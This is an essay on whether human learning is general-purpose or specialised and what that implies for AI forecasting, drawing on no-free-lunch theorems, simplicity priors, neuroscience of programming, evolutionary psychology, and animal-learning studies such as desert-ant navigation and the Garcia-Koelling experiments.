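# Is human learning general-purpose? The evidence and its consequences for AI forecasting

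## What it means to call learning general or specialised

People learn chess, calculus and computer programming, although none of these existed while the human brain was evolving. They learn some other things, such as a first language, with little teaching, but they learn many things slowly and a few not at all. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) explain this pattern in three main ways. The first is that the brain is a general-purpose learner, a system that uses one learning procedure to gain competence in many unrelated domains, including some that natural selection never shaped it for. The second is that the brain is a collection of specialised learners, each with a procedure or some starting knowledge fitted to one kind of problem. The third is that the brain is a general learner, but inborn signals (pain, hunger, an interest in other people) and culture steer it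 towards the right lessons.

In 1950 Alan Turing likened a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. Evolutionary psychologists later described the mind as a set of special-purpose adaptations. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, reviews this history in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and judges both views probably wrong.

The answer matters for AI forecasting. If one compact learning procedure explains the breadth of human abilities, engineers may only need to find that procedure and run it on enough hardware and data to build general AI. If the explanation is evolved priors (assumptions that natural selection put into the brain through the genome), a machine must get those assumptions from engineers who write them in, a very large body of training data, or a search that repeats some of evolution's work.

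The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, a single family of algorithms works well across the domains that occur in the real world, so a better algorithm helps in all of them at once and AI could improve fast. Under the ensemble hypothesis, general ability comes from combining many narrow problem-solvers, so progress in one domain does little for the next and improvement is slow. The post describes itself as exploratory, and its two hypotheses are hard to separate, because the ensemble may include a process that makes new narrow solvers on demand, which looks much like a general learner. Part of the difficulty is that "general" has several meanings.

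### Range, unity and evenness

Range is the set of tasks that a learner can master, however long that takes. It matters to a forecaster who wants to know what a machine with human-like learning could do, and whether it could move into occupations that do not exist yet. Human range is wide, but it falls far short of universal intelligence, the ability to do well across all computable environments. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) recounts a dispute in which Demis Hassabis accused Yann LeCun of confusing the two.

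If humans can learn a wide range of things, a single procedure might do all the learning, or evolution might have produced many procedures that together cover the range. This is the question of unity. The answer affects how many separate inventions a general AI needs, and whether one discovery would bring all the abilities or just one of them.

Learning is even to the extent that the learner finds every kind of task equally hard, and human learning is far from even. Chollet cites experiments in which people found near-optimal shortest routes through a small set of points but did worse than a very crude rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. Such unevenness suggests that people have priors that help with some tasks more than others. This matters for estimates of data and compute, because a machine without those priors has to make up for them with more of either.

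A learner can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a learner with forty specialised procedures could have a wide range but no unity. A learner that used one procedure with a strong built-in preference would have unity, but would find some things much easier to learn than others.

### What a learner starts with and what it learns from

In Chollet's scheme, a task presents situations, accepts responses and returns a score, often with some feedback. For example, chess is a task and a board position is a situation. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns examples or feedback into skill at a task. The skill is separate from that procedure, so a finished chess program may play superbly but be unable to learn anything.

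A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others before it sees the data. Sample efficiency is how little data the learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A prior raises sample efficiency if it suits the task and lowers it otherwise.

An adult at her first chess lesson has a visual system that evolved and, according to many psychologists, an evolved expectation that objects persist when they go out of view. Earlier in life she learned language and the idea of taking turns, and she played other games for years. The lesson teaches her how the knight moves. She seems to learn very quickly if we count only the data from the lesson, but counting from birth includes about twenty years of waking experience.

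Comparisons with AI systems require the same choice. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Afterwards the model may pick up a new format from three examples, but that count leaves out the data it saw in pre-training. Any claim about the relative sample efficiency of humans and models depends on whether pre-training corresponds to childhood, to evolution, or to some of each.

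Chollet also warns that a higher score on a known task may not reflect a better ability to handle anything new, because a developer can raise the score by building in knowledge or adding large amounts of training data. He therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skills over a stated scope of tasks.

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. They count training compute in total FLOP and processing speed in FLOP per second. The estimates in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" method range from the computation in one childhood to the computation in the whole of evolution. Which of these extremes a forecaster should use depends on which priors the machine has to acquire for itself.

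### Twenty switches and a lamp

A small example shows how much a prior matters to learning. Suppose twenty switches, each either up or down, control one lamp through a fixed rule. The switches have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings, and the learner has to predict whether the lamp is on or off.

A learner with no prior treats every possible rule as equally likely. It answers correctly for each setting it has seen and guesses on the rest, where it is wrong half the time on average. Its expected error over all settings is therefore half the fraction it has not seen. To reduce that error to 10%, it must see 80% of the settings. That takes about 839,000 examples if no setting repeats, or about 1.69 million if settings are drawn at random and can repeat.

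A second learner considers only "and" rules, such as "the lamp is on when switch 3 is up and switch 7 is down". Each switch must be up, must be down, or does not matter, so there are 3^20 such rules, about 3.5 billion. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, gives the standard bound on the number of randomly drawn examples that such a learner needs:

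m = (ln H + ln(1/d)) / e

H is the number of rules considered, e is the maximum tolerated error, and d is the maximum tolerated chance of an unlucky sample. With H = 3^20, e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the numerator is 21.97 + 3.00 and m is about 250. This many examples is enough, but fewer may do. For the learner with no prior, the bound gives about 7.3 million examples, far more than the direct count, so it can be very loose.

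So a prior has reduced the data needed from 839,000 examples to 250. But the same prior is a handicap when the true rule is of another kind. Suppose flipping any switch changes the lamp, as with a stairwell light. Every "and" rule that ignores at least one switch matches this wiring on exactly half of the settings, no better than a coin toss, and more data will not help.

Some learners fall between these two. One that allows up to three "and" rules joined by "or" has at most 3^60 hypotheses and needs only about 690 examples by the same formula, because the data requirement grows with the logarithm of H. But Mohri notes that, on a widely held assumption in complexity theory, no learner confined to rules of this form can find a good one in a computationally efficient way as the number of inputs grows. A learner that searches a certain larger family of rules can, though it needs more examples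 by the same formula. Data and computation are therefore substitutes to some extent, which is one reason to treat sample efficiency and FLOP separately in forecasts.

The learner with no prior is the most general kind. It can eventually learn any rule, it uses the same procedure for each (memorising the answers), and it learns them all equally easily. But it can only answer cases it has already seen, so it is of little use until it has seen nearly all of them. Human learning cannot be general in this way, because people extend what they learn to new cases.

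### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published a general version of this result for supervised learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, a version for search and optimisation in 1997. They are known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged with equal weight over all possible problems, every algorithm does equally well on the cases it has not yet seen. (For supervised learning the result needs some conditions on how one scores errors.)

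The proof is a counting argument. After the learner has seen 250 settings of the switches, 2^1,048,326 rules still fit its observations. For any unseen setting, exactly half of those rules turn the lamp on and half leave it off, so any prediction is wrong under half of them. The "and" learner does better than chance on the "and" rules and worse than chance on the others, by the same total amount.

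Goldfeder and colleagues invoke the No Free Lunch theorem against definitions of general AI that cover everything computable. The theorem does rule out a learner that beats all others on every problem. It is a much weaker objection to the kind of breadth people have, because it depends on weighting all problems equally, and nothing in the world corresponds to that weighting. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says explicitly that his theorems do not recommend a uniform distribution over problems; he uses it as a tool for proving other things. Chollet similarly points out that our universe, with its particular physical laws, is itself a specialised environment.

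Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which the no-free-lunch theorem for search holds. All search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values of any problem across its inputs always gives a problem that is also in the set. For example, a map of hills would have to be no more likely than the same heights rearranged at random. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

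Wolpert responds to his critics that we cannot tell which algorithm suits the world's problems just from knowing that they are unevenly distributed. He illustrates this with two scientists who test several methods on held-out data. One then adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the one that did worst. Without some assumption about the world, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first scientist. Everyone prefers the first scientist anyway, so everyone already holds a prior, though it has not been successfully written down.

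### Simplicity as a prior

The usual candidate for that prior is simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the equal-likelihood assumption absurd for real situations and argue that induction works given a general bias towards structure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, make simplicity precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. In the lamp example, a complete table of answers takes 1,048,576 bits, and hardly any possible table has a much shorter description. An "and" rule takes about 32 bits, plus a fixed amount for the program that reads it.

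If real problems mostly have short descriptions, one learner that prefers short descriptions could work in a great many domains. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that real problems are mostly like this. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images with no meaningful spatial layout, and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, and the simplicity of the solutions they found accounted for most of their performance. The paper also reports that untrained language models with random weights already prefer simple continuations of a sequence of numbers. These problems are not a neutral sample, because people assemble data sets where they expect to find a pattern. But they are problems people care about, which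 are the relevant ones for a claim about human-like breadth.

Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter have assumed a prior and then shown that some algorithms do better under it, which his theorem always allowed. He is correct, but whether one prior is broad enough for nearly everything remains an open practical question.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that a general-purpose learner is possible, at least as an ideal. The argument starts from Solomonoff induction, which predicts by combining every possible program and giving shorter programs more weight. Its total prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that of any rival program by no more than roughly the rival's length in bits, so one procedure can compete with every specialist. But the gap can still be large. If a specialist's code contains a million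 bits of relevant background knowledge, the general learner may accumulate up to a million bits more error before it catches up, and an animal that has to find food this week may not have time for that.

How simple something is also depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues address this by measuring a description's length relative to everything the learner can already consult. For example, the words "text of *Hamlet*" are a sufficient description for someone who owns a copy. Their theorem guarantees that a rival can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so neither brains nor AI systems run it. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that neural networks lean towards it as preliminary.

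Their discussion of evolution is the most relevant to human learning. In their example, creatures each compute one fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, and every possible function is equally common in the population. Each day the creatures face a new input, and those that answer wrongly die. The survivors of the first three days have answered correctly three times, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance, and 18 in 19 of them die. Selection can strengthen an existing bias in the population, but it cannot create the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues attribute that first bias to chemistry, because molecules form simple computing arrangements more often than complicated ones. Selection then adds information to the genome, and education, culture and personal experience add more within a lifetime.

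A defender of general-purpose human learning can accept all of this, including the inborn priors, but has to claim that most of those priors are broad, helping with chess and calculus as much as with finding food, and that more specific knowledge comes from experience. A defender of specialised learning holds that much of the specific knowledge, about faces or grammar or other minds, is already in the genome. Chollet gives one reason to expect a limit on how much is inherited this way, because natural selection can pass very little information into the genome, and only about things that affected survival and reproduction and stayed stable over long periods.

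## The case that people are general-purpose learners

Many versions of this view start from the work of Vernon Mountcastle, the neurophysiologist who discovered in the 1950s that the cerebral cortex consists of repeating columns of cells. In 1978 he proposed that local circuits throughout the cortex do qualitatively similar work. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his claim that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". If one kind of circuit handles seeing, speaking and planning, it could plausibly handle chess too.

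Mountcastle's claim was narrower than the claims others have built on it. He said it had nothing to do with Karl Lashley's older idea of equipotentiality, that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. Jeff Hawkins, whose 2004 book *On Intelligence* popularized the proposal, took him to mean that every region runs the same algorithm, but according to Information Philosopher, Mountcastle spoke only of a similar processing function. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), Mountcastle allowed that the mode of processing may vary between the large divisions of the brain. Two areas could also process signals in the same way but learn by different rules, so uniform processing would not show that the whole cortex learns in the same way.

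### The brain as a universal learning machine

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell 2015) extended the idea to the whole brain. Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a prior over possible programs, an initial utility function (a measure of how well things are going for it) and a learning procedure. It takes in observations, produces actions, and keeps revising the program that connects them so as to raise its expected utility. The program is nearly empty at the start, and the data determine what it becomes. The machine turns into a visual system if it is trained on images, and into something like a human mind if it is trained on the real world from inside a human body.

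Cannell accepts that people are born with learning and reward machinery, a rough brain layout, and a small library of simple circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system. Newborns, for example, have basic taste detectors and a simple fear response. Experience refines both, which is how adults come to like coffee and beer. He thinks people learn all the other significant mental algorithms. He contrasts this view with the "evolved modularity" of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in which the mind has separate programs for ancestral problems such as recognising faces or watching for predators.

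Cannell also sketches how one learner could manage tasks as different as reading and counting. In his account, each cortical area learns to process some kind of signal. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, learn to open and close the connections between areas. Choosing where to send a signal is much like choosing a movement, and a series of such choices amounts to a small program. He says researchers generally agree that the basal ganglia route signals in the cortex, but he is unsure how flexible the routing is.

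The article's boldest claim is that 99.999% of the adult mind, measured as information, comes from culture. Cannell gives no calculation for this figure. Even if it were right, the remaining 0.001% could matter a great deal, as the one-line restriction to "and" rules did for the twenty switches. Cannell says that any practical learner needs good priors, but he takes the success of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) as evidence that a small prior is enough.

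The hypothesis is difficult to test by looking at what people fail to learn. Cannell points out that an old Intel 486 chip is a general-purpose computer even though some computations would take it longer than our lifetimes, so human failures might only reflect limits of time and memory. This is a fair point about universality, but forecasters care about what people can learn in a few decades. If failures don't count against the hypothesis, it needs support from other evidence, which Cannell looks for mainly in experiments where brain areas took on the work of a different sense.

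### What "learning from scratch" means

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more precise claim in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026). A part of the brain learns from scratch if its output at first helps the animal no more often than chance, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. The hippocampus, which stores memories, is a simple example because it can't help until there are memories to recall. A neural network with random starting weights also learns from scratch.

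Byrnes thinks that the cortex (in which he includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum and the cerebellum all learn this way. He estimates that together they make up over 90% of the brain's volume. He excludes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which work from birth. In his view, these older structures must produce any useful behaviour that a newborn has not already learned, perhaps in the womb. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

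Learning from scratch is very different from being a blank slate. Byrnes holds that the genome supplies the rules by which connections change, the rules for producing output from moment to moment, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. He adds that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 different parts would still meet his definition. So a brain could learn from scratch and still be a collection of specialised learners. Byrnes thinks it isn't one because he also believes that the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm throughout.

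Learning from scratch can even produce behavior that looks like instinct. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, a bird hatches able to recognize good song but not to sing it, and it learns to sing by trial and error, judging its attempts by that inborn standard.

A reader versed in neuroscience objected that people may need strong, informative priors to learn anything worthwhile. Byrnes answered that a system can have a strong bias and still learn from scratch, and gave the example of convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. In an ordinary fully connected network, a unit that looks at an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 adjustable weights, and learning to detect an edge in one corner doesn't help the network detect the same edge in another. A convolutional unit might look at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, with 25 weights, and the network applies the same 25 weights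 all over the image. The design builds in the assumptions that useful patterns involve neighbouring pixels and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. But the weights start out random, and the network's first answers are worthless.

The reader accepted the logic but doubted that the distinction was very useful. In principle, a learning rule could set every connection to its adult value in a single step. The brain would then have learned "from scratch" even though the genome supplied nearly all the content. The case is extreme, but the objection is a good one, because the important question for forecasting is how much specific knowledge the inborn rules and wiring contain, which the definition doesn't specify.

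Byrnes has a separate argument that the brain's learning algorithms contain little built-in content. He thinks a learning algorithm has to rely on regularities that hold almost everywhere, for example that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. He can see how an algorithm based on such principles might eventually invent quantum mechanics, but not how a hugely complicated one could, because quantum mechanics is so unlike anything in the ancestral environment. This is weak evidence by itself, since it depends on what Byrnes can imagine and on an achievement of a few highly trained physicists. The same reasoning is stronger when applied to skills that millions of people learn.

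### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, applied it to such skills in November 2025, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why AI models, in his view, generalise dramatically worse than people. His argument goes like this:

1. When a skill was useful to our ancestors for millions of years, people may be good at it because evolution gave them a prior for it. Sutskever thinks there is a strong case for this in vision, hearing and movement. Robots can become dexterous after huge amounts of simulated training, but a robot that picks up a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does seems to him well out of reach.
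2. Mathematics and coding did not exist until recently, so evolution cannot have given people a prior for them in the same way.
3. People nevertheless learn them from relatively little data, and perform them reliably.
4. So whatever makes people good at learning is probably not a complicated prior. It is something more fundamental, and people "might have just better machine learning, period".

The dates support the second step. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use* dates programming to about 100 years ago and complex mathematics to around 3000 BC. Complex mathematics has therefore existed for about 200 generations, and in most of them very few people did any mathematics beyond simple counting. Sutskever first included language in his list too, but he was right to then emphasize mathematics and coding, because spoken language is old enough for natural selection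 to have acted on it.

His support for the third step is more anecdotal. He imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100. He likens AI models to the first, and the second resembles someone he knew as an undergraduate. Most people do not learn that fast, and a child usually takes more than ten years to get from counting to calculus. Human learning in these subjects is quick only in the sense that it takes less data than AI models use.

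Sutskever also gives evolution a larger role than his slogan suggests. He suspects that evolution hardcoded the emotions, and that they help people judge how well they are doing long before a task ends. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to decide which socks to wear. His position is therefore close to the view that inborn signals guide a general learner. He also says that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make human learning harder to copy. He has a view about what the missing learning principle is but declined to describe it, so nobody outside his company can assess it.

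Every useful learner needs a prior, so "better machine learning" most plausibly means that people have a broad prior, perhaps a preference for simple explanations, and an efficient way to search for explanations that fit it.

### Do new skills reuse old priors?

The argument assumes that if a skill is new, evolution did not prepare people for its parts either. Sutskever's own remarks about driving show why this is doubtful. Driving is too recent for people to have evolved to do it, but teenagers learn it in about ten hours. He suggests that this is partly because human vision is so good, and believes that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. If an evolved prior for vision makes driving easier, evolved priors for space, quantity or language might do the same for mathematics and coding. Geometry could draw on the abilities that animals use to find their way, and arithmetic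 on a rough sense of which pile is bigger.

Programming is the best test case because several groups have scanned people's brains while they read code. The brain's language system is an obvious candidate for reuse, since most code consists of words and symbols arranged by a grammar. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova and colleagues (2020) gave people problems in code and problems with the same content in sentences, first using Python, a text-based language, and then ScratchJr, a graphical one. The language system responded strongly to the sentences but weakly or not at all to the code.

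Logic is a better candidate. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of expert programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. Reading code activated a network in the frontal and parietal lobes, mainly on the left, that overlaps with the one used for formal logic. From the pattern of activity there, the researchers could tell a "for" loop, which repeats a step, from an "if" conditional, which runs a step only if a condition holds.

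Eleven years of practice might have created those patterns. So Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, scanned 22 university students before and after their first programming course, a semester of Python. After the course, Python code engaged the students' reasoning network. But plain English descriptions of such code had already engaged the same network before the course, and its activity had distinguished "for" loops from "if" conditionals. The patterns before and after the course also shared information. The students seem to have learned a new notation for operations that their brains could already represent.

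This small study tests the premise directly and weakens it for coding. Students pick up Python in a semester partly because they arrive with the logic. They may have learned that logic earlier, since by the time they reach university, people have followed recipes, obeyed rules with exceptions and done many years of school mathematics, any of which might have taught them about loops and conditionals. Bedny, in Rosen (2025), *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program*, says that the foundations are there "by the time you get to college" and only suggests that people might be born with them.

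If the students learned the logic in childhood, Sutskever's conclusion still stands, because a general learner could have acquired it then and reused it later. If they inherited it, he is wrong that evolution contributed little to coding. But an inherited grasp of "if" and "repeat" would help with cooking, law and planning a hunt as much as with Python. A defender of general-purpose learning can accept a prior this broad, which is quite unlike a module for detecting predators. For mathematics, the answer depends largely on what infants already understand about number and space.

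Mathematics and coding are also a biased sample of the tasks that evolution did not prepare us for. People designed mathematical notation and programming languages and kept the versions that others could learn, so mathematics and coding are probably easier for us than most such tasks.

### The argument from machine learning

Artificial neural networks show that it is at least possible for a single learning procedure to cope with problems as different as sight and grammar, which some people once doubted. In 2015, Cannell pointed to image recognition, speech recognition, language tasks and Atari games. Byrnes points to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which engineers have trained to produce text, images, music and control signals for robots. In each case the network starts with random weights, and a general training method adjusts them to improve its results, so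 nobody has to write in the rules of grammar or perspective.

Engineers still do some of the specialising. An early commenter on Cannell's article pointed out that "deep learning" is a vague name for many architectures, with settings that people have to adapt to each task. A text model and a robot controller may also differ in how they represent their inputs and what counts as success. The evidence supports a family of closely related procedures, with far fewer procedures than domains.

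Whether the brain uses such a procedure is a separate question. Cannell grants that backpropagation, the standard calculation of how each weight in a network should change, is not biologically plausible, but he thinks the brain may do something equivalent. He also reports that many different learning algorithms develop features like those in the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, and he calls this a computational proof that the brain uses one learning algorithm. But if many algorithms produce the same features, we can't infer from those features which algorithm the brain uses, or whether it uses only one. The commenter added that whenever an AI technique is in fashion, somebody claims that the brain works the same way.

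The commenter also objected that the networks of 2015 needed much more data than humans do, such as huge collections of labelled photographs, a million pairs of translated sentences, or days of continuous play at an Atari game. The commenter took this as a sign that humans have stronger priors. Ten years later, Sutskever looked at the same kind of gap and concluded that humans have a better learning procedure. The gap alone is consistent with either explanation, but it is a problem for Cannell's case, which relies on deep learning being a good model of what brains do.

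### Test scores and the multiple-demand network

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, now usually called *g*, explains it. Supporters of general-purpose learning sometimes cite *g* as evidence that people learn through a single mechanism.

However, *g* describes differences between people. Suppose everyone had the same general-purpose learning procedure and differed only in how much they had practised each subject, with practice in one subject unrelated to practice in another. Their scores in different subjects would not correlate, even though they had learned every subject with the same procedure.

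Suppose instead that the mind had 100 separate abilities, and that being good at one did not make a person more likely to be good at another. If each test drew on 50 abilities at random and a person's score were their sum, any two tests would share about 25 abilities, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. A general factor would appear even though the mind had no general ability. Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman in 1916. Good health and good schooling could also produce a general factor by improving many separate learners at once. And most such tests measure a person's current skill, not the learning procedure that produced it.

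The multiple-demand network is more relevant because it concerns what happens inside one brain. The neuroscientist John Duncan gave this name to a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of demanding task, including mathematics, logic and problem-solving. Ivanova and colleagues found that the network responded strongly to code, on both sides of the brain and for both programming languages. Code is far too recent for humans to have evolved a brain region for it, so people evidently have some machinery they can use for new kinds of problem.

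It is unclear how general that machinery is. Liu and colleagues used a memory task as their comparison, and the network they found was mainly in the left hemisphere and overlapped with the one used for logic. Programming may therefore use both a general resource for difficult tasks and something more specific to reasoning. Shared activity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each point in a brain scan averages over a very large number of neurons, and two tasks may use different neurons in the same place.

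Even if the network is fully general, it may not do the learning. It might hold instructions in working memory and direct attention while specialised learners elsewhere acquire the skill. Similarly, the scheduler in a computer's operating system is active whichever program is running, but it isn't used to write the programs.

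## The case that human learning is specialised

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that the mind consists mostly of specialised learners. They reason that natural selection is the only known process that builds complicated, useful organs, and that it can only favour designs that helped animals reproduce in the past. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators, choose mates, raise children and notice when someone cheated them. Cosmides and Tooby therefore expect the mind to contain mechanisms suited to those problems, and see no reason to expect one suited to any wider class of problems. People can play chess and program computers, but in their view this is a side effect of those mechanisms, and modern people generally do such things poorly and unevenly.

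### The argument from natural selection

Part of the case for specialisation is that it is efficient. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, because a monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard but can dive into the bushes to escape an eagle. With only one alarm call, the others would not know which to do. Cosmides and Tooby infer that when two problems need different solutions, two specialised mechanisms will do better than one compromise. But extra mechanisms also need extra brain tissue and genes, so we cannot predict from efficiency alone how many there will be.

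Cosmides and Tooby also make a much stronger claim, that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive and reproducing at all. One reason is that learning by trial and error requires a standard for what counts as an error, and that standard differs between domains. Having sex with a sibling is a serious mistake, but so is refusing to help one. They conclude that there must be as many specialised mechanisms as there are incompatible standards of success. This doesn't follow, because one learning procedure can serve several standards. For example, the method used to train a chess program to win can also train a second copy to lose if the programmer reverses the score. Evolution may have supplied many inborn signals of success and failure and a single procedure that learns from all of them.

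Another reason is that nobody can observe some of the relevant facts within a lifetime. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

C < r × B

C is the reproductive cost to the helper, B is the reproductive benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings). Suppose that helping her brother costs a woman 3 and brings him 4. Half of 4 is 2, which is less than 3, so selection favours genes that make her refuse. Her brother's genes do better if she helps, because he gains 4 and half of her cost is only 1.5. Their mother is equally related to both children, so her genes also do better if the woman helps, since 4 is more than 3. The woman's family will therefore encourage her to help, and nothing she sees in her lifetime will show her that helping is bad for her own genes.

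This is a good argument that some human preferences do not come from experience. But it tells us more about what people want than about what they can learn. A general learner could discover by observation how stones fall, where the river is and what most words mean. (Cosmides and Tooby follow Noam Chomsky in thinking that children could not discover grammar this way, which is a separate dispute.)

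Cosmides and Tooby's last reason is that a learner without built-in content has too many possibilities to consider, since the number grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem. The learner with no prior in the lamp example had this trouble. But they define a general system as one with no content to guide it, and hardly anyone defends such a system. A preference for simple explanations also reduces the number of possibilities, and it isn't specific to any domain, such as snakes or siblings. People need priors, but the argument does not show that those priors are domain-specific.

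Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general, as long as they are embedded among specialised ones. This brings them closer to Byrnes, who holds that the cortex learns from scratch while the hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth. The remaining dispute is over whether the specialised parts do much of the learning.

Cosmides and Tooby's best example is social reasoning. A person who breaks a social contract takes the benefit without doing what was required in return. A person who makes a threat can mislead in two ways, by bluffing or by carrying out the threat after the victim has given in. Rules for catching cheats therefore do not catch bluffs, and a single learner would have to acquire both sets of rules and know when to use each, which Cosmides and Tooby consider very demanding. But people also learn the rules of bridge and poker and rarely mix them up, and nobody thinks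 they have an inborn mechanism for each game.

### Learning mechanisms as organs

C. R. Gallistel, a psychologist who studies animal learning, makes a more direct argument, because it concerns the learning procedures themselves. In *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules* (2000), he claims that we should no more expect a general-purpose learning mechanism than a general-purpose sense organ. Eyes have lenses because of how light behaves, and he thinks each learning mechanism similarly has a structure that reflects the particular problem it solves.

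His main example is the desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor*, which searches the hot Tunisian plain for dead insects. The ant twists and turns on its way out, but after finding food it runs more or less straight back to its nest, a hole one millimetre wide that may be 50 metres away. In 1981 Wehner and Srinivasan picked up ants as they turned for home and released them more than half a kilometre away, on ground they had never seen. The ants ran in the direction that would have led to the nest had they not been moved, to within a degree or two. They went slightly further than the correct distance, stopped, and began to search for the nest.

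These ants could not have used landmarks or a scent trail, so they must have kept track of their own position. Biologists call this path integration, and sailors call it dead reckoning. The ant has to work out how far it has moved in each short interval, split the movement into an east-west part and a north-south part, and keep a running total of each. Suppose it walks 20 metres east, 30 north, 10 west and 6 south. Its totals are 10 metres east and 24 north, so the nest is 26 metres away (the square root of 10² + 24²), about 23 degrees west of south.

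The ant learns its position from a single trip and does not improve with practice, so some people object that this isn't really learning. Gallistel replies that they assume learning means gradually strengthening something. His reply is persuasive because the ant's route is different every time, so its genome cannot specify its position in advance.

Gallistel also describes how honeybees learn the sun's daily course, which they use as a compass. Dyer and Dickinson (1994) took bees that had only ever seen the sun in the last four hours of daylight, when it was in the west, and released them on a heavily overcast morning. Returning bees perform a dance whose angle gives the direction of food relative to the sun, so the researchers could calculate where each bee took the sun to be. The bees danced as if the sun stayed in the east until about noon and then jumped to the west. They have a very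 strong prior that is useful only for the sun. Because they had never seen a morning sun, Gallistel concludes that the rule "east in the morning, west in the afternoon" is built in and that experience only adjusts it to the local sky.

Gallistel then asks why anyone should expect a general mechanism in addition to all these special ones. The obvious reason is that people, unlike ants, learn things that none of their ancestors needed. He also argues that Pavlovian conditioning, the usual candidate for a general mechanism, is a specialised way of working out which events predict which others, and after how long. He cites experiments in which animals needed the same number of rewards to learn even when researchers lengthened all the time intervals by the same factor. But knowing what predicts what is useful in nearly every domain, including food, weather and other people's moods, so a mechanism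 specialised for this would still be very general.

In *The Principle of Adaptive Specialization as It Applies to Learning and Memory*, Gallistel accepts that brains may store every kind of memory in the same way, just as a computer stores both sounds and pictures as bits. He thinks the specialisation is in the calculations that extract knowledge from experience, so finding that all neurons store information by one mechanism would not refute his view.

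### Rats, illness and noise

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, produced the best-known evidence that animals learn to connect some signals with some outcomes more easily than others. Many psychologists had long assumed that an animal could learn to connect any signal with any outcome about equally well. In the experiment, rats licked a spout that supplied saccharin-sweetened water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste and the light-and-noise signal separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

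The results can't be explained by the taste being easier to notice, because both groups would then have avoided it more. Nor can they be explained by illness being the worse punishment, because the ill rats would then have avoided both signals more. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, so he and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets. Rats that were shocked learned to avoid pellets of a particular size, while rats that were made ill learned to avoid a particular taste.

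However, Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original experiment had no control groups. Even without learning to connect the two events, a rat that feels ill might be wary of any unusual taste for a while, and a rat that has just had a shock might be nervous of lights and noises. In 1981 Miller and Domjan found both effects, but the effect of a shock had gone five minutes later and the effect of illness within six hours.

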